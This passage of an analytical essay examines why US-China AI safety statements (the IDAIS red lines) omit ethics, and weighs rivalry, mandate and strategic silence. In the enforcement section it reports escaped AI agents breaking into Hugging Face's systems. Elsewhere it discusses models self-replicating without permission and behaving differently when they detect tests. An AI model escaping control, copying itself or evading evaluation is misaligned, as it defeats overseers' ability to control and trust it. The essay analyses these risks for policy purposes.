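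Values and rivalry overlap as causes, so values may explain some of the distrust. Americans would worry less about a Chinese lead in AI if China were a democracy, and when Rubio spoke of what the "Chinese system" would always do, he was partly judging its politics. But this distrust is a different problem from whether governments can agree on safety without agreeing on ethics. The two governments don't seem to disagree about whether AI should be able to copy itself without permission, but each doubts that the other would keep a promise to prevent it.

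Rivalry doesn't explain everything either, because a government can forbid dangerous systems at home without a treaty. Fear of falling behind may discourage it from doing so, but there are plainer reasons too:

- **Doubts about urgency.** A major state-affiliated think tank in China accepted that loss of control is a real risk but gave it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.
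- **Economic growth.** Singer and colleagues found that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was innovation, and that the country had no binding safety requirements for its most advanced models in mid-2025.
- **Technical difficulty.** In May 2026 Concordia AI's monitoring project reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers know how to refuse a request for a nerve agent, but have no equally reliable way to make a model honest with its testers.

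Rivalry best explains why there are no joint rules, while the lack of strong domestic rules has more to do with concern for economic growth and doubts about the danger. Unfinished definitions make both kinds of rules harder to adopt, since a legislator can't easily write a law around a word like "consistently". None of these obstacles is a disagreement between Chinese and Western ethics.

### From drafting to enforcement

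Scientists and governments have shown that people with different politics can describe the same dangers, often in similar words. Enforcing a red line is harder because someone must decide exactly where it goes, inspect AI systems, and act when one crosses it.

Some of this work requires little agreement on ethics. If a Chinese model copied itself onto servers in Virginia, the two governments could warn each other, compare records and delete the copies while still disagreeing about censorship. Something similar has already happened between companies, without the engineers needing a view on Chinese politics. The Straits Times reports that escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful for the job.

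Governments would need confidence in each other's records, and a procedure. Bessent has said that either country should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

Other cases would raise ethical questions. Suppose a provincial government gives an AI agent access to every resident's messages and bank account, then approves each of the agent's requests for more access. The government's records would show that the system was properly authorised. A foreign inspector might still see the undue power that the Beijing signatories warned about, and the two could not resolve their disagreement by checking the logs.

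Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who wrote about the UK AISI incident, objects more broadly that it is naive to expect verification to take the politics out of AI. People would still dispute where to place the red lines, where the test data come from, and which abilities to restrain. Dong also complains that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect some firms and make export controls look respectable. A threshold could work this way. If regulators set it just above what American closed models can do and just below what Chinese open models allow, it would favour American companies, whatever the regulators intended.

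The best reply starts from Dong's own example of arms control. American and Soviet negotiators chose missile limits for political reasons, and each side wanted numbers that suited its own forces. Once they had agreed on a number, each side could use satellites to count the other's missiles without accepting its reasons for choosing that number. A limit chosen for political reasons can therefore still be checked impartially. The bargaining is also mostly about advantage, and people can reach a deal on that without agreeing on what is right.

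This reply works well for replication, where inspectors can check whether a working copy appears on another machine. It works less well for deception because, as Dong acknowledges, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a missile does not. It doesn't work for power-seeking by approved systems, because inspectors would have to agree on what undue power is before they could count cases of it.

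Enforcement also gives power to institutions that have other jobs. China's internet regulator oversees the country's rules on AI safety and also polices what people may publish online. The Beijing plan would require some national body to have the authority to inspect every advanced model and stop its release. If the regulator gained that authority, it could block a model that copies itself, but also one that answers questions about Tiananmen Square. An American administration with similar authority might favour companies whose owners support it. A scientist who signs a red line on replication does not endorse censorship or favouritism, but the powers needed to enforce that red line would make both easier.

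Governments could limit the problem by giving international inspectors a narrow task, such as testing only whether a model can copy itself and reporting only a pass or a fail. The auditors in the Beijing plan would have the broader task of judging each country's regulations. They would have to decide whether a Chinese rule forbidding certain political answers counts as AI safety.

How long any agreement lasted would depend on why each side joined. Bessent's explanation, that America can talk because it leads, describes a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense. If Chinese models caught up, this reason for talking would disappear, though fear of what those models could do might replace it. A rule that slowed the leading country's research would be the first to come under strain. The incident channel is more likely to last, because a warning that a model has escaped is useful to both countries whichever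 is ahead.

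## Is the omission a deliberate silence, or does it have a plainer cause?

Even if safety and ethics are separable, meaning that people can agree on the first without agreeing on the second, that may not be why the scientists left ethics out. Strategic silence is a claim about their motives, that they left the subject out on purpose because raising it would lose them signatures or political access. Both claims can be true. Two neighbours of different religions can mend a shared fence without settling any question of theology, and they may also avoid the subject because they expect a quarrel.

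There are two plainer explanations, and they make different predictions. The organisers may have called the meetings to discuss extreme risks, so that ethics was never on the agenda. Or the signatories may think preventing a catastrophe matters more than the subjects they left out.

| Explanation | What should be missing | What else we should find |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic silence | Mainly the subjects that would upset somebody | Drafts or memories of subjects that the group dropped, and signatories who avoid those subjects elsewhere too |
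| Mandate | Everything outside extreme risk, whether or not it is sensitive | Organisers who announced a narrow purpose beforehand, and signatories who sign broader texts elsewhere |
| Priority | Whatever the signatories rank lower | Signatories who give ethics little room wherever they write |

These causes can also work together. People who worry most about catastrophe are likely to call meetings about it, and a narrow agenda suits anyone who wants to avoid an argument about censorship.

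### When silence is evidence

Marco Polo's book doesn't mention the Great Wall, which is weak evidence that he never reached China, though some readers have doubted his journey because of it. An argument from silence works only if a real visitor would have mentioned the wall, and most of the wall that tourists see today was built long after his journey.

The missing subjects are evidence of strategic silence only if the scientists would otherwise have mentioned them. They met to discuss AI systems that escape human control, so they probably would not have written about discrimination in hiring, whatever their motives.

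We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the main cause of the omission is either separability (the drafters found that they didn't need ethics, so they left it out), strategic silence or mandate, and that each is equally probable at the start. We then estimate how likely the omission would be under each cause. To revise the probability of each cause using Bayes' rule, we multiply its starting probability by this likelihood and divide the result by the sum of all three products.

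| Main cause | Probability before | Chance of omission | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 0.333 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.32 |
| Strategic silence | 0.333 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.34 |
| Mandate | 0.333 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.34 |

Omission is slightly less likely under separability, because drafters who saw no risk in mentioning ethics might have added a sentence about it. But no candidate's probability changes by much more than one percentage point. Adding priority as a fourth candidate, also with a 0.95 chance of omission, would leave each of the four with a probability of about a quarter.

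The omission would be stronger evidence if one of the possible causes made it unlikely. For example, if the organisers had called the meetings to discuss AI policy in general, their mandate would hardly explain why the statements don't mention jobs. If the chance of the omission under the mandate explanation were 0.20 instead of 0.95, the probability of that explanation would fall to about 0.10.

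### Subjects that nobody needed to avoid

Worry about Chinese officials would not explain why the IDAIS groups left out jobs and discrimination. A drafter with that worry would have avoided censorship, but China's own official texts cover jobs and discrimination, and a commentary in China-US Focus even proposes algorithmic bias as a subject for joint research by the two countries. The mandate and priority explanations do predict that both subjects would be left out.

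The absence of harmless subjects can shift the odds between a narrow mandate and strategic silence. If that absence is three times as likely under a narrow mandate as under strategic silence (another invented figure), someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now think a narrow mandate three times as likely as strategic silence.

The Venice statement also suggests that the drafters were not holding back mainly because they were about to meet Chinese officials. If that were the reason, the statement should have more about rights, since no such meeting followed in Venice, but it only mentions privacy. Still, anyone who hoped to meet Chinese officials again would have been careful there too.

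The mandate explanation fits some omissions badly. The campaigners behind the 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gave examples of what a red line might forbid, including AI command of nuclear arsenals and lethal autonomous weapons, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported. None of the five Beijing lines forbids putting an AI system in command of nuclear weapons, though that risk is as extreme as any on the Beijing list. At least one signatory, Zeng Yi, was willing to discuss it. He told a panel in Washington in April 2026 that there was no reason to give AI such decisions, and that he had raised the matter at the UN Security Council three years earlier, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

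In the text that Noema published, the Venice signatories wrote about chips as a tool for verification and referred to "broader geopolitical tensions", but they also left out the American export controls on chips sold to China. Anyone writing about chips and cooperation between the two countries had an obvious reason to mention these controls, so the omission is some evidence of a deliberate silence.

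Concentration of power is harder to classify. Most people would consider it a catastrophe if a government used AI to make itself impossible to remove, so a mandate to discuss extreme risks could have included it. But many researchers use "extreme risk" to mean mass death or loss of control, and the drafters may have left it out by habit.

### What the organisers set out to do

The IAPS guide for organisers is the closest thing to a published plan for the dialogues. One of its three authors, Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum, had helped develop the Ditchley meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The guide is dated 31 October 2023, the day the Ditchley statement came out.

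The paper recommends that dialogues concentrate on catastrophic risks from AI systems that don't do what their developers intend, because participants would have time to discuss each harm only superficially if every possible harm were in scope. It adds that other risks still matter and that other dialogues could address them. This is good evidence for the mandate explanation, because one of the organisers wrote down this reasoning more than four months before the Beijing group drew up its red lines.

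The guide also advises keeping quiet about some subjects. It suggests that facilitators could ask participants to set aside broader disagreements, such as those over the role of the United States and China in the world, though it calls this a difficult trade-off because those questions are important. It also suggests spending little time on military uses of AI, because people who think about national security tend to think about winning. That advice would better explain why the statements leave out autonomous weapons than a focus on extreme risks does. It would also fit the London group's decision to write about cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists but not by states.

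The guide supports limited strategic silence about rivalry and weapons, but its examples do not include censorship or human rights. It is also a general guide, not the agenda of any IDAIS meeting, and the IDAIS groups departed from it by giving prominent attention to misuse as well as loss of control.

Later descriptions of the meetings are consistent with a narrow purpose. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the Beijing meeting focused on how to safely develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Noema's editor, Nathan Gardels, argued after Venice that the scientists had influence because they were impartial and knew the technology firsthand. By that reasoning, they would have had less authority on labour law or policing, and so an innocent reason to leave such subjects to others.

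In another IAPS guide, *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for topics that unofficial US-China meetings could discuss without revealing how to build dangerous systems or how advanced a country's systems were. Red lines qualified, but discrimination and jobs probably would too. Concerns about secrecy therefore help explain why red lines were an attractive topic, but not why the ethical subjects are missing.

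### What participants have said

The published accounts from FAR.AI, Noema and Tsinghua do not describe any subject that an IDAIS group agreed to avoid. A draft in which the group had struck out a sentence on mass surveillance would come close to proving strategic silence, at least on that subject. Drafts that never mentioned surveillance would favour the mandate explanation, but less strongly, because people can censor themselves before they write.

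Toby Ord, who signed in Beijing, told reporters that "when it comes to AI safety" and the red lines there was "remarkable agreement", Silicon UK reported. The meeting was about AI safety, so his opening words don't imply that other subjects went less well.

At the panel in Washington, Xue Lan, another IDAIS signatory, came closer to describing a strategy. He said that, given the rivalry between the two countries, "we need to find safe zones" where both have an interest in working together. His examples were AI safety and helping poorer countries share in AI. Choosing safe zones means leaving some other subjects out. But Xue was describing what governments and scientists should do next, and did not say that the IDAIS drafters had worked this way or that ethics was the subject to avoid.

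One person who attended unofficial US-China talks in Thailand told DefenseScoop (2024) that such meetings have to make officials on both sides comfortable enough to recommend a subject to their leaders. Former officials then pass on what they heard to old colleagues, sometimes over a beer. A drafter who wants officials to recommend a subject has a motive to leave out clauses that would embarrass them. This makes strategic silence plausible but doesn't prove it, because the motive would have existed even if nobody at IDAIS had thought of mentioning ethics.

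Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* gives a participant's account of other meetings of this kind. The Chinese side concentrated on present problems, including chip restrictions, the registration of models, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophe and loss of control. If Chinese participants are willing to bring up content rules themselves, censorship isn't entirely off limits, although explaining a rule to foreigners is much safer than criticising it. The account also suggests that without an agenda, a joint text might have had more about present problems and less about self-replication.

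The first US-China government meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had no settled agenda. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Ryan Hass, a former American official, calls the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and advises both governments to agree on the agenda before they meet again. An organiser who had seen this could choose a narrow subject simply to have a useful conversation.

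*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed such a system to Chinese officials in September 2026, and that the proposal similarly left out a contentious subject, chip export controls. In these accounts of official talks, trade in chips is the subject that causes trouble. If the IDAIS drafters were avoiding subjects that divided their governments, they would have had more reason to avoid chips than discrimination.

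### What the same people sign elsewhere

If the signatories left out ethics because their governments would object, they should be just as careful in other public texts, but several have not been.

| Text | What its authors wrote about ethics | IDAIS signatories who backed it |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on AI Risk*, 2023 | Nothing | Bengio, Hinton, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Named mass unemployment and human rights violations | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Song, Robinson, Ya-Qin Zhang |
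| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Named losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Xue |

The first of these, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single 22-word sentence that compares the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. An American organisation published it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It didn't need Beijing's approval, and it still doesn't mention ethics. This suggests that people who write about extreme risk often leave ethics out even when they don't have to consider Chinese politics, though in this case the omission may simply be due to the statement's length.

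The later texts are more informative. *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* (Charbel Raphaël, 2025), a post by one of the organisers, lists Ya-Qin Zhang, a founding convener of IDAIS, among the signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Zhang was therefore willing to sign a text that refers to human rights, although no IDAIS group has made a comparable reference. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, told its audience that mass surveillance and social scoring were among the possible red lines, so it was willing to use those terms.

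A month later the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which opposes a rush to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Yao and Zhang signed it, and Zeng said on the Washington panel that he and Xue had also backed it. The reference to civil liberties is in the introduction, so a signatory could say he had endorsed only the statement itself. But someone who expected trouble over the words "civil liberties" would probably not have signed the page at all.

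This is strong evidence against the idea that the scientists left out rights because the Chinese signatories could not sign a text that mentioned them. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they could have signed such a text, but left rights out because Chinese officials would have received it less favourably. Neither the *Global Call* nor the superintelligence statement names a government that violates rights. Both also appeared after the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice groups had finished their work, and the signatories may have grown bolder by 2025.

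Priority may well explain why Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang called meetings about extreme risk. For guests who specialise in rights or ethics, such as Mary Robinson and Zeng, the agenda they accepted better explains what they signed. Robinson is the former UN human rights chief, so her signature on the Venice statement clearly doesn't mean she thinks human rights are unimportant, and she signed the *Global Call* a year later.

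### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics care more about the effect of leaving ethics out than about the scientists' reasons. In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Bengio and Russell had signed. They argued that it focused on imagined future dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands. The same objection would apply to the IDAIS statements. By contrast, the 2026 declaration from The Elders lists three urgent areas: peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment, including the water and electricity that data centres use.

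The organisers explain the omission as a division of labour between forums. The IAPS guide points to a series of workshops on AI ethics and governance, held since 2019, where people from Eastern and Western countries discuss AI without concentrating on catastrophe. A commentary in Tech Policy Press similarly proposes that large conferences hold separate panels for different kinds of risk, so that participants stop talking past one another. The American experts whom Geopolitechs describes add that laws and institutions, however imperfect, already cover jobs, privacy and copyright, while nobody has built the equivalent for AI systems that escape control.

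The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about an AI catastrophe makes people worry less about immediate harms such as bias. In their three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

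That is reassuring about public opinion, but it is weaker evidence about access to people in power. A scientist who spends an hour with a minister discussing self-replication can't use that hour to discuss face recognition. The critics' argument is stronger here, because the IDAIS groups did meet senior officials and nothing guarantees that a workshop on ethics will get the same audience. But adding a sentence on human rights to the statement wouldn't have solved this, because someone would still have had to use part of the hour to talk about them.

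### Do the dialogues serve Beijing's interests?

Other critics object to the Western scientists working with Chinese ones. Before the Washington panel, which Senator Bernie Sanders organised, Fox News quoted Representative Pat Harrigan as complaining that Tsinghua has direct ties to the Communist Party and that Sanders was giving China a say in how America handles AI. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

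Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Less than five months later, Bessent himself was proposing the alert system to Chinese officials. This suggests that he saw some use in talking, though it doesn't refute his criticism, which was about who sets the standards.

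Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, that China benefits when international texts leave "AI safety" undefined, because this hides the term's authoritarian meaning in China. The IDAIS drafters are open to this criticism because they never defined safety spending. A clause excluding political censorship would have been easy to write in English, but it might have lost them the Chinese signatures, so this is one of the places where a deliberate silence is most believable.

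R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes binding limits, on the grounds that they hurt whichever side keeps its word. Its main examples are Japan, which left the naval treaties in 1934 after its partners had planned their fleets around them, and the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. This is a serious objection to the Beijing plan, because nobody can yet verify all the red lines. But it has little to do with ethics, since a treaty that also protected free speech would be no easier to verify.

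Meetings like these have also long drawn suspicion. During the Cold War, scientists from both sides met at the Pugwash Conferences to discuss nuclear weapons. According to the IAPS guide, some people thought the conferences too friendly to communism, others thought them too hostile, and President Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. Today, some Chinese observers suspect that Americans propose safety rules when their lead is small and they want to slow others down, according to Geopolitechs.

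### Can the Chinese signatories speak freely?

The IAPS guide concedes that Chinese participants are likely to have closer ties to their government than Americans do, and that this may limit what they can say. It compares them to the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. Singer and colleagues nevertheless conclude from dozens of interviews that the leading Chinese experts appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, whatever the Party's motives for supporting them.

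Limits on speech affect what we can infer from silence more than what we can infer from speech. Yao didn't have to warn that AI might eliminate humanity, so his warning is decent evidence of what he thinks. If he could not criticise state surveillance without repercussions, we can't infer his opinion of it from his silence.

At the Washington panel, for example, Sanders opened by warning that AI could read every email and track every purchase. When he asked what China was doing about the risks of AI, Xue listed laws on personal information and data security and admitted that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there". He did not mention the Chinese government's use of AI to watch people. An independent critic of surveillance would probably have mentioned it. But few advisers to any government volunteer such criticism at a foreign legislature, so the omission is only weak evidence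 of fear.

The Western signatories had more freedom, so their silence is a little more informative. The IAPS guide recommends the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. If the organisers adopted that rule, a Western participant who had argued unsuccessfully for a clause on surveillance could have described the dispute afterwards without naming anyone. None appears to have done so. Anyone who wanted another invitation had a reason to stay quiet, but with dozens of signatories across five meetings, a serious dispute over ethics would have had many chances to leak.
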